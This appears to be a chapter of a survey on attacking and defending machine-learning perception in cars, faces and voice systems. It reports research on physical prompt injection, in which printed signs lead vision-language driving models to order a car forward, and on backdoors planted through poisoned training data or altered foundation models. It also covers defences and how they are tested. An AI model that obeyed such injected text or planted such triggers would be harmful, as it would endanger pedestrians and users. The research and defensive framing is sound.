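Although a person with a few cones can hold up only one driverless car at a time, a problem that affects many cars at once can stop much of a fleet. A power cut across San Francisco in December 2025, which was not an attack, had this effect. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that 1,593 of its cars stood still for at least two minutes. People had to move 64 of them manually. The city's emergency managers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times that afternoon and repeatedly had to wait on hold.

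Cars that run the same software tend to react to a problem in the same way, and their requests for help all go to the same staff. If 1,600 cars each needed three minutes of help and 80 people were on duty, clearing the queue would take an hour, even if cars normally get help at once. SlashGear also sees the stoppage as a sign of how much the cars rely on a good internet connection. An attacker who cut that connection, or made many cars ask for help at once, might cause a similar jam, though we can't tell from the power cut how hard this would be.

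### Misleading a planner from the roadside or the next lane

An attacker may be able to stop a car without blocking its path. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that checks whether ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes left beside the road, can make a car's planning software stop or abandon a manoeuvre without good reason. The tool tried many arrangements of objects and found nine previously unknown faults in three planning programs from open-source driving systems. The researchers studied the consequences in simulation and with recordings from a real vehicle, so they did not show that a box could stop a commercial taxi. A developer can fix some of these faults by letting the car pass closer to roadside objects, but this leaves less room if a child steps out from behind one.

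Another driver can exploit the way a driverless car predicts movement. Suppose a vehicle in the next lane drifts towards the car at half a metre a second. A simple predictor that extends this movement for three seconds puts the vehicle 1.5 metres further over. If that is in the car's lane, the car brakes. The other driver can straighten up after half a second, having moved only 25 centimetres.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) searched for small changes to a vehicle's path that would cause the largest errors in predicting where it would go next. These changes increased the prediction error by more than 150% in tests on three models and three collections of recorded traffic. On a real road, the attacker would have to drive the calculated path accurately while staying close to the target.

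A phantom made of false LiDAR points could also mislead the car's predictions. Zhang, Luo and colleagues think existing spoofing techniques could achieve this if the phantom moves and persists over many frames. A real vehicle does both without special equipment. The researchers also note that planning errors depend on the scene, so a movement that causes braking on one road may have no effect on another.

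### Driving models that read text

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes pictures and text and answers in text. Developers hope its general knowledge will help in unusual situations for which they have few training examples. DriveLM, for example, takes pictures from six cameras, answers a series of questions about what is in the scene and what may happen next, and then chooses an action such as braking.

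An ordinary sign recogniser picks from a fixed list of signs, which doesn't include a piece of card with "proceed" written on it. A vision-language model can read the card and may treat the word as an instruction, much as a voice assistant may follow instructions in a calendar invitation.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs for this purpose without access to the models' weights. Their software searched for the words and colours that worked best across a set of pictures. Wording mattered more than colour, but in one scene with pedestrians crossing, a "proceed" sign made DriveLM proceed in one set of colours and not in another. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so an attacker could choose a language that few passers-by understand.

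On driving pictures the researchers did not use to design the signs, DriveLM running on OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 81.9% of the time with a sign and 2.1% of the time without one. With InternVL, an open model, the rates were 51.3% and 33.1%, so the attack added only about 18 percentage points.

The researchers then put a printed sign in front of a small robot car whose path was blocked by another robot. They photographed the scene with the car's camera in different positions and lighting, and counted how often each model gave the order to proceed. GPT-4o did so in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the other robot and 92.5% when it was to one side, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17.4% without a sign to 54.3% with the sign on the other robot and 42.1% with it to one side. One of GPT-4o's answers included a warning that moving forward could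 cause a collision, but still gave the order because the sign suggested that it was safe.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker does not know what the user has asked the model to do, but does know the model's name, which was "Nova" in the tests. In a small trial with four models, an instruction addressed to Nova worked on all of them, while one addressed to "Bob" worked on none.

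They also tested instructions printed on objects such as paper bags, using a small ground vehicle that sent pictures to a server and received driving commands back. Across six models, between 80% and 98% of attempts succeeded. An attempt counted as a success if the model's answer contained the attacker's chosen word. The table shows how the success rate fell with distance for four of the models, all now about two years old.

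| Model | 1 metre | 2 metres | 3 metres | 4 metres | 5 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 82% | 70% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 98% | 89% | 71% | 28% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 96% | 96% | 85% | 53% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 81% | 67% | 50% | 36% | 5% |

These distances are very short for a road. A car at 50 km/h covers 3 metres in about a fifth of a second. To look the same size at 30 metres as at 3 metres, an object must be ten times as wide, so a paper bag would have to be the size of a billboard. A hand-held sign is therefore a more plausible threat to a car waiting at a crossing than to one moving at speed.

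In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) used an adversarial patch instead of readable text. They inserted it into 992 driving photographs, covering about 1% of each picture and changing the pixels there only slightly. They asked each model which object was most likely to affect the car's next decision, and counted the attack as a success if the model reported a stop sign that was not there. The attack succeeded in 40.3% of cases with GPT-4o and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. Two earlier kinds of patch fooled GPT-4o less than 2% of the time.

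The researchers prepared the patch on other networks, so these rates show that it transferred fairly well. But the rates are for edited photographs, and they don't show whether a car would stop when the model reports a stop sign. A defence designed to find and remove patches cut the rate for GPT-4o to 16.8%. The researchers also tried printed patches in ten real road scenes, which is too few to say how often the attack would work in traffic.

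False instructions could also come from inside the car. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) altered the text given to several driving models, for example by adding a driver's spoken order or passengers' conversation. They found the models vulnerable to these changes, although most handled bad weather better than driving networks that don't use language. The tests used recorded driving data, so the models' outputs did not control a car.

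None of this shows that a sign could take control of a car on sale. Ling and colleagues say that vision-language models are still too slow for most safety-critical control, and that developers mainly use them in supporting roles, such as describing a scene. Liao and colleagues note that most of the models that plan a car's path directly are closed commercial systems. For their tests, Liao's team rebuilt two such models from published papers, and a rebuilt model may lack the original's safeguards.

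### Signs that a car has to obey

A car has to obey signs such as "road closed" and "no entry", including temporary ones that are not on its map, so its model cannot just ignore all text, which would be the simplest defence. Ling and colleagues tested software that hides all text in the picture before the model receives it. This was their most effective defence, but it also hid useful signs. Hiding only suspicious keywords kept more of the useful signs visible but stopped fewer attacks, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in ordinary words. Telling the model to ignore text in its surroundings also stopped some attacks, but not all.

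Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, measured both kinds of mistake by showing seven models helpful and misleading text. Their main tests were picture editing and household tasks, not driving. When GPT-4o edited pictures, it followed plain misleading text in 7.8% of cases and helpful warnings in 55.9%. With the most effective wording, it followed misleading text in 28.7% of cases, still far below the rates that Burbano's and Ling's teams reported for the same model.

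The difference in tasks probably explains much of this gap. Chang and colleagues gave the model a clear order that conflicted with the text in the picture, whereas the DriveLM task is an open question about what the car should do, so a sign can more easily influence the answer. A car firmly instructed to follow its route might therefore resist a false sign better, but it might also ignore a real one.

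The proposed defence uses three models. The first lists any instructions in the scene, the second decides whether to follow them or the user, and the third makes the plan. With this defence, GPT-4o followed helpful text in 99% of cases and misleading text in 0.7%, compared with 65% and 8% without it. GPT-5, which had ignored almost all text, went from following helpful text in 3.7% of cases to 97%. DeepSeek, a smaller open model, reached only 38%, so the defence depends on how well the model can judge a sign. The two extra steps would also add a delay that may be too long for a moving car.

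A driving system could also limit how much a sign can change what the car does. If a separate planner rejects any path that would hit someone, a false "proceed" sign cannot send the car into a pedestrian its sensors have detected. This check would not help against a false "road closed" sign, because stopping is nearly always an acceptable plan, so an attacker could stop the car with a piece of card instead of standing in front of it.

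## Tampering with training data and models

An attacker who reaches a network before it goes into service can plant a weakness instead of searching for one. Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a network learns something false. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. For example, an attacker can train a network to make a chosen mistake whenever it detects an everyday object, such as a pair of sunglasses or a traffic cone. Poisoning corrupts the network that makes every comparison, not just one stored photograph as a morph in a passport does.

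Most developers rely on others for part of the training work. They collect pictures and recordings from the web, pay outside firms to label them, and often start from a network that someone else has published. An attacker can tamper with the data, the labels or the network, and gets another chance whenever the developer updates the product with new data.

### A yellow note on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed how a dishonest supplier could sell or publish a network with a backdoor. They used a collection of 8,612 pictures of American road signs, which the network had to sort into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the stop sign pictures, pasted a yellow square the size of a sticky note onto each sign, and labelled the copies as speed limits. They then trained the network on the original and altered pictures together, which amounts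 to solving this problem:

minimise [the sum of L(f(x), y) over ordinary pictures] + [the sum of L(f(x′), t) over marked pictures]

Here f is the network, L the loss, x an ordinary picture with its correct label y, and x′ a marked picture with the attacker's label t. A large network can make both sums small by learning to label ordinary signs correctly and to output t when a sign has the yellow square.

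The finished network classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without tampering. A buyer who tests such a network only on photographs of unmarked signs will not find the backdoor, however many they use. But average accuracy can hide side effects. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on unmarked speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer might notice by checking each kind of sign separately.

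Gu and colleagues tested the attack physically with a single photograph. They stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, and the tampered network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. Stickers need a computed pattern to fool a network that hasn't been tampered with, but here an ordinary sticky note was enough.

### Worn objects as triggers

Wenger, Passananti and colleagues tested the idea on faces in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020). They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven kinds of worn object, and trained three networks to name the person pictured. In the main test, a quarter of the training pictures showed someone wearing the trigger object, and all of these were labelled with the same volunteer's name. The table shows how often the trigger made each network give that name for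 a new photograph. Without a backdoor, the rate was about 10%, as expected with ten people.

| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Temporary tattoos (two designs) | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Earrings also reduced the networks' ordinary accuracy, to 63% on DenseNet. The cause was their position. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the attack's success rate on VGG16 rose to 99%, and when they moved sunglasses off the face, it fell to 81%. Face networks learn to rely mainly on the middle of the face, so a trigger at the edge has little influence on their output.

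A quarter of the training data is a lot for an outsider to control, so Wenger and colleagues also tested an attacker who supplied pictures of only 10 of the 75 people in a collection and poisoned a quarter of those pictures. The attack's success rate ranged from 68% with white tape to 100% with sunglasses. An attacker does not need photographs of people wearing the object, because real sunglasses and bandanas also set off backdoors that the researchers had trained with digitally pasted ones.

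These networks matched each face to a name from a fixed list. Police face-matching systems and phones compare embeddings instead, and people are enrolled after training, so the attacker has no name to attach to the trigger.

### A recording that matches many voices

Speaker verification presents the same difficulty. *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2020) addressed it by giving different triggers to different groups of training speakers, on the assumption that a new customer's voice would resemble one of the groups. The attack succeeded at least 45% of the time in every test. But an attacker might have to play 40 six-second triggers, and few banks would allow four minutes of noise.

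In *MASTERKEY*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) needed only one recording, about three seconds long and designed to resemble many speakers. They added it to the training data under many speakers' names, so the network learned to place it close to all of those speakers. A larger training collection is more likely to contain someone who sounds like any given customer. When the poisoned collection covered 100 speakers, the recording matched 201 of 921 new people. With 400 speakers, it matched all 921.

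With 15% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded every time against the simplest of six networks and 72% to 88% of the time against the others. However, the recording had already fooled two of the networks more than half the time before any poisoning. It fooled one of them 52% of the time without a backdoor, but as little as 43% of the time when smaller shares of the data were poisoned, so the poisoning may have added nothing there. The evidence is stronger for two other networks, which the recording had rarely or never fooled before. Poisoning 1% of their data raised its success rate to about 40%.

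Guo and colleagues also played the recording from a loudspeaker up to a metre from a phone, and it usually succeeded more than 80% of the time against four poisoned networks. In a telephone test, they called another phone and passed the received sound to their own networks, because they had no bank system to attack. They give the success rate as 80% in one part of the paper and as an average of over 60% in another.

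Other triggers are less conspicuous. Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, used clicking sounds to impersonate up to 50 speakers, succeeding up to 95% of the time. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes a backdoor triggered by an emotional tone of voice, which succeeded up to 98.9% of the time but required poisoning 5% to 10% of the data. According to the survey, a trigger also has to work in real rooms and on different devices, which is not always feasible.

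### Two cones beside the road

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, considered a dishonest firm that labels road pictures for a car maker. Their trigger was two traffic cones, one standing and one fallen, in a set position near the lane boundary, an arrangement unlikely to occur in ordinary roadworks. The researchers pasted the cones into training pictures and redrew the lane lines to lead into the next lane.

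The researchers report about 96% success with less than 3% of the data poisoned, but their detailed results measure the error in the predicted direction of travel. On pictures with cones, networks trained on clean data were wrong by 1 to 3 degrees on average. After the researchers poisoned 20 of the 3,626 training pictures, or 0.6%, the average error on four networks was 16 to 25 degrees. A car that drives 10 metres at 20 degrees to its lane moves 3.4 metres sideways, roughly the width of a lane.

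Someone who inspects the pictures might notice the false lines, so Han and colleagues also hid the poison in pictures with correct labels. Software usually shrinks pictures before training, and with common methods the result depends mainly on some of the original pixels. The attacker changes those pixels to solve this problem:

minimise |p − a| + |shrink(p) − b|

Here a is an ordinary picture of a right-hand bend, b is a small picture of a left-hand bend with the cones, and p is the poisoned picture. An inspector who looks at p sees a right-hand bend with the correct label. Once p is shrunk, the network receives the left-hand bend with the same label, and learns to turn the wrong way when the cones are present. This attack produced average errors of 21 to 35 degrees. The attacker has to know which shrinking method the developer uses, or prepare pictures for each of the common ones.

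In a demonstration on a real road, a small ground vehicle turned left at a right-hand bend and hit trees. The team also tested a Baidu Apollo self-driving vehicle and published examples from these tests, but did not count successes.

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trigger that needs no exact shape: spots that look like mud on the road or the lens. When the view changed, its success rate averaged about 25 percentage points higher than that of earlier triggers. But real mud might also activate the backdoor, so a car maker testing in winter could discover the fault before the attacker uses it.

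### Backdoors in models that others adapt

Speech developers now often download a foundation model, a large network that another group has trained on many hours of speech, and fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own task. Gu and colleagues had already found that a backdoor could partly survive retraining. When they retrained their American traffic sign network on Swedish signs, the yellow square still cut its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

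Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, attacked two speech foundation models without their original training data or any knowledge of their later use. They gave each model one more round of training on about 115 hours of speech, with and without a siren in the background, to solve this problem:

minimise K × D(h, v) + L

Here h is the model's internal representation of speech with the siren, v is a fixed list of numbers, D is the distance between h and v, L is the loss on ordinary speech, and K sets the balance between D and L. Whatever the speaker says, the siren pushes h towards v, which leaves later stages with little information about the words or the voice. The siren sharply reduced performance on all nine tasks the researchers tried, including speech recognition and speaker verification.

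In a physical test, one loudspeaker played speech and another played the siren, each a metre from a laptop's microphone. The backdoored recogniser got about 83% of words wrong, compared with 17% without the siren. The siren also raised the error rate of a recogniser without the backdoor from 15% to 25%, so the sound itself caused a small part of the effect. This attack can disable a voice assistant but cannot make it recognise a command the attacker has chosen.

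A passing ambulance could set off the siren backdoor and reveal that something was wrong, so Yun and colleagues trained another version to respond to a beep followed by a bark. That sequence produced an error rate of 82%, compared with 12.5% when the same sounds were played in reverse order.

*GhostWord* (2026) reports that its backdoor in two speech recognisers weakened slightly but remained highly effective when loudspeakers played 50 sentences and the trigger. Unlike the siren, this trigger had to come at the right moment.

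*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by one person's natural voice, so the attacker does not have to play any sound. As little as two minutes of that person's recorded speech is enough to train it. In tests on two speech recognisers, the person's ordinary speech set off the attacker's chosen behaviour 90.2% of the time in Whisper-medium and 97.0% in Parakeet. Other people's voices set it off 1.7% of the time in Whisper-medium and never in Parakeet. Software that looks for added sounds would find none, and the transcript does not show whose voice triggered the behaviour.

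### What checks can find

The simplest check is whether a downloaded model is the file its maker published. A repository can list a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file is altered. In 2017 Gu and colleagues found that 22 of the 39 models in a popular collection had no checksum. The checksum of another model did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned this. Digital signatures also show who published a file, but neither measure helps if the publisher is the attacker.

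A developer can inspect a labelling firm's work by sampling it. If 20 of 3,626 pictures have false lane lines, a random sample of 100 has about a 43% chance of including at least one. The developer might still take a single bad label for an honest mistake, and would miss the pictures that change only when software shrinks them.

Wenger and colleagues tested four automatic tools on their face networks, and all performed poorly. One found a backdoor in 60% of the networks with dot stickers as the trigger but in none of those with tattoos or bandanas. Another identified about 40% of the poisoned pictures, but removing them and retraining reduced the attack's success by less than 2%. This is unsurprising, since a quarter of the collection was poisoned, and about 17% of the remaining pictures would still be poisoned, which is enough for most of the triggers.

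Detectors do much better when their designers know what to look for. A standard method found at most 28% of the recordings that Guo and colleagues had planted. Their own method, which they designed to detect their attack, found all 50 planted recordings in a collection of 2,550 without a false alarm.

*STEP* (2026) describes a detector that works while a speech system is in use. It alters each recording and checks whether the system's answer is unusually stable or fragile, since a trigger can cause either. Its average equal error rate was 4.5%, and it also worked on sound played through the air. At that rate, a household that gives 50 voice commands a day would have two or three genuine ones flagged.

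Extensively retraining the whole model can remove the siren backdoor. But this takes a lot of computing, and a developer has to repeat it for each task, so downloading a model saves much less work.

No backdoor appears to have been publicly confirmed in a face recognition product, voice assistant or car on sale. In all the studies above, researchers planted the backdoors themselves in research models. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that products have no backdoors, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and a single wrong turn or false match looks like an ordinary error.

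### Poisoning one's own photographs

People can also use poisoning to protect themselves from companies that copy photographs from the web to build face databases. Fawkes, a program that Shan, Wenger and colleagues published in 2020, slightly alters users' photographs of themselves before they post them. The changes move each photograph's embedding towards a different person's. A company that collects the altered photographs stores or learns the wrong features, so a new, unaltered photograph of the user should not match them.

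Shan and colleagues reported at least 95% protection, and at least 80% if the company also had some unaltered pictures. In their tests against commercial services, the protection worked every time. Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues released a similar tool, LowKey, in 2021. They designed it to withstand the face detection and alignment that come before recognition, and reported that it cut the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's services to below 1%.

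Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues objected in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that people who alter their photographs have less chance to adapt than the companies that collect them. The owner alters a photograph once, and it must fool every network later applied to it. Suppose an altered picture scores 0.20 against a new photograph of the same person on today's network, below a match threshold of 0.40. If next year's network scores the same pair at 0.65, the protection fails, and the owner cannot take back the copy in the company's database.

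Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that a company could get this result just by waiting for better networks. It could also use the public tools to alter photographs of people it can already identify, then train a network to recognise them despite the changes. They concluded that people need legal limits on face recognition instead.

The Fawkes team had already met a version of this problem in January 2021, when it reported that a change to Microsoft's service seemed to have weakened the program's protection. It released a stronger version that April, but an update does nothing for photographs already collected. The team argued that because databases keep growing, enough newly altered pictures could eventually outweigh the old ones. That may work against a system that averages all of a person's photographs, but a system that compares each photograph separately needs only one good match to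 identify someone.

The objection is convincing for anyone who wants to stay unrecognised for years. *Face De-Identification* also describes methods that edit pictures after capture as the most vulnerable to re-identification. Altered photographs may still hinder a company that uses an older network, but their owner cannot know which network a company uses or when it will be replaced.

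## Hardening the model and the duty to test it

Random pulse timing, liveness checks and confirmation on a phone work outside the neural network. A developer can also change the network itself, either by training it on attacks or by combining its outputs so that a small patch provably cannot change the result.

### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the network learns from altered pictures with correct labels. The developer looks for the weights, w, that solve this problem:

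minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of [the largest L(f(x + d), y), with no element of d larger than ε]

The part in brackets is the problem the attacker solves. At each step, the training software attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, so the next attack is against a slightly stronger network.

Adversarial training makes the network less accurate on ordinary pictures because the network has to give up faint cues. Suppose a pixel is on average 0.005 brighter in pictures of one object than in pictures of another. The difference helps the network a little, but an attacker who can shift the pixel by 0.01 can reverse it. The training therefore teaches the network to ignore this pixel and thousands like it.

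The best results so far come from small pictures. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. As of April 2026, its leading network classified 93.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 73.7% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. Undefended networks classify nearly 100% of the unaltered pictures correctly. On a similar collection with 100 categories, the leading network scored 75.2% on unaltered pictures and 42.7% on altered ones.

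The leading CIFAR-10 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). They trained it on 300 million artificial pictures. Researchers commonly use a ten-step attack during training, so each training step takes about nine times as much computing. From many smaller training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% however much computing a developer used. They estimated that matching people would take 25,000 powerful processors about 3,000 years. In their small test, people also scored only about 90%. Some of the changes had made a picture look like something else, so the test itself accounts for part of the remaining gap.

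A network trained this way may still fail when the attacker makes a different kind of change. A sticker alters few pixels but can change them by any amount, so it can exceed the limit ε assumed in training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues found in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that training on attacks helped one widely used network cope with changes in structure but not with changes in colour. Developers can include stickers, shadows and coloured light in the training, but they have to anticipate each kind of attack before an attacker uses it.

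Randomised smoothing replaces this guesswork with a guarantee. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the commonest answer. Yan and Yin give the size of change that cannot alter that answer:

R = (σ ÷ 2) × [z(p) − z(q)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p and q are the shares of the most common and second most common answers, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, p is 90% and q is 10%, R is about 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, so the guarantee covers changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.006, which has a size of 0.6. It does not cover turning a single pixel from black to white, which has a size of 1, so this kind of smoothing offers no guarantee against a sticker.

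### Covering every place a patch could be

A covered patch cannot affect the model's answer. The defender does not know where the patch is, but can cover each part of the picture in turn. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, does this with a set of square masks large enough that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is.

The system first classifies the picture once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree, it takes each masked picture that produced a minority answer and classifies it again with every possible second mask added. If a minority answer stays the same under all the second masks, the system returns it. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

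Suppose a clean picture of a stop sign gets the answer "stop" with every possible pair of masks. An attacker then adds a patch. One mask hides the patch completely, so the picture with that mask is identical to the clean picture with the same mask, and the answer is "stop" whatever second mask the system adds. A wrong answer can come only from a mask that leaves some of the patch visible. Adding the mask that hides the patch changes that answer back to "stop", so the system rejects the wrong answer. The system therefore settles on "stop" whether that was the majority or the minority answer at first. This proof holds for any pattern in the patch, including one designed by an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

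Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly under every pair of masks. This condition is hard to meet for road signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) used 36 masks, which make 666 combinations if each mask can also pair with itself, and allowed a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of German road signs on one network and 4.8% on another. On the first network, it certified no speed limit signs, because a mask over the middle hides the digits that distinguish 30 from 80.

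Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on masked pictures, which raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%. With the defence running, the better network classified 93.7% of unaltered signs correctly, compared with 99.2% for the same design with ordinary training and no defence. The researchers trained each version once and tested 2,000 pictures.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a successor called PatchCURE certified 53.4% of pictures against a patch covering 2% of the area and classified 81.4% of unaltered pictures correctly. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims 75.5% certified at the same patch size, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser, using only one round of masks. But its voting rule seems to have a gap. The rule looks for an answer with exactly as many votes as there are masks hiding the patch,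 which was six in the paper's tests. If there is none, it returns the majority answer. Suppose there are 36 masks, and the patch fools the network under 29 of the 30 that do not hide it. The correct answer then gets seven votes, no answer gets exactly six, and the wrong answer wins by majority. Until someone resolves this, the lower figures are safer to rely on.

Certified accuracy also doesn't measure protection against attacks outside its assumptions. Two stickers can defeat a guarantee against one, and Eykholt and colleagues used several on their stop sign. PatchCURE certified no ImageNet pictures against two patches that each covered 4.6% of the image area. A patterned shirt or face mask is larger than those patches, and a projected light or a shadow can cover the whole sign. These figures are also for networks that give each picture one label. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to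 pictures with several labels, but a car also has to locate each object.

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test photographs, but a car on the road cannot determine whether its current picture is clean. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with 2% patches that fooled the undefended network every time. PatchCURE recovered the right answer for 62% of them but could not certify any. Zhou and colleagues' own method recovered 49% and certified 25%. A car could use certificates by slowing down whenever its current picture lacked one, but it would then slow down for many harmless pictures too.

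Defences also need to be fast. With 36 masks, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would need 1,080 classifications a second, and nearly 20,000 if every picture needed every pair of masks. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, proposes scoring defences on speed, computing needs, how well they adapt to new threats and how easily people can interpret them.

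### Defences that failed when attackers knew about them

Many defences without a proof looked strong only because they were tested with an unsuitable attack. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack software can't use it to choose how to change the image. The network itself is no stronger, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then apply the resulting change to the real system.

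*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on hiding or distorting the gradient, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated all 13 defences it studied, although their inventors had tried to test them against attackers who knew how the defences worked.

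In a more recent example from RobustBench, a research team added a step to two leading networks to remove small variations in their internal values. Both networks seemed to improve under the standard attack, but an adaptive attack, designed to account for the defence, reversed the result.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy under the standard attack | Accuracy under the strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
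| 10 categories | Original | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 10 categories | With the added step | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 100 categories | Original | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| 100 categories | With the added step | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In a fair adaptive test, the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and designs a new calculation to defeat it. If the system has a detector as well as a classifier, the attack has to fool both at once. If the defence uses random noise, the attack has to average over the noise, as attackers already do for camera angles and room echoes. The tester should also keep adding steps to the attack until its success rate stops rising.

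Some simple checks reveal a faulty test. An attacker who may change every pixel by any amount can replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to nearly zero. If it does not, the attack software is broken. An attack with access to the model's weights should also do at least as well as one without. Comparisons between attacks need equal conditions, but Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) found in *AttackBench* that researchers often compare a new attack with older ones using different settings and numbers of calls to the network.

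By this standard, several encouraging results are weaker than they look. Saxena and colleagues report that their defended network classified 85.7% of patched signs correctly, but they designed the patches to fool the network without its masks. Only the certified figure of 60.0% holds against an attacker who knows about the defence. The test of production cars on the car park roof was not adaptive either, because nobody redesigned a patch for a car that had resisted it.

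### Whether real attackers go to this trouble

An adaptive test assumes a skilled and patient attacker, but some researchers doubt that such attackers are the main danger. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that much of the research in the field deals with tiny changes to pictures without showing that any attacker needs to keep them tiny. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can cover it or knock it over, which also works on human drivers.

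Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made a similar argument about practice in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). This collaboration between industry and university researchers could not identify a real attacker who used gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Outsiders cannot see such a system's gradients or query it freely, so changes that need no knowledge of the model are more practical. The argument is weaker for a smart speaker or a car, because an attacker can buy one and experiment on it.

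The known crimes mostly support the sceptics, because none of the perpetrators needed to calculate an adversarial pattern. The Shanghai fraudsters animated portraits they had bought, the direct debit gang cloned voices, and the man in Denver used traffic cones.

Incident databases show the same thing, within limits. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that separates real incidents from exercises. It lists the Shanghai fraud as an incident and MITRE's own use of a physical pattern to fool a commercial face identification service as an exercise. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed ATLAS cases and other supposedly real-world attacks. It found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, and that others would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. The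 AI Incident Database depends largely on news reports, so it can record a crash or a wrongful arrest but misses attacks that go unreported, such as a wanted man passing a police camera unrecognised.

How much the lack of reported attacks proves depends on how often an attack would be noticed and reported. Suppose one successful evasion in 100 is. If there had been 100 evasions, the chance of finding no reports would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 evasions, it would be about 0.004%. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against a thousand or more such attacks, but poor evidence against a few dozen. It is stronger evidence against attacks with conspicuous results, such as a sticker that causes a crash, although investigators would have to recognise the sticker as the cause.

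Another reply to the sceptics is that only one person has to do the calculation. Once someone publishes a working pattern, others can print it without understanding gradients, just as petty criminals use hacking tools they could not have written. This is a concern for a product with many identical copies, such as the car model that missed stop signs in the roof test, although a software update may stop a pattern working.

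The sceptics are right that most defensive effort should go first to stopping cheap attacks, which are already causing losses, but that does not justify leaving adversarial patterns out of testing. A maker can test a product against published patterns for little more than the cost of printing them, and should do so at least where a successful attack would go unnoticed.

### What the law asks for

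Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. It also requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to threats such as data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples. Makers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum success rate for resisting any attack.

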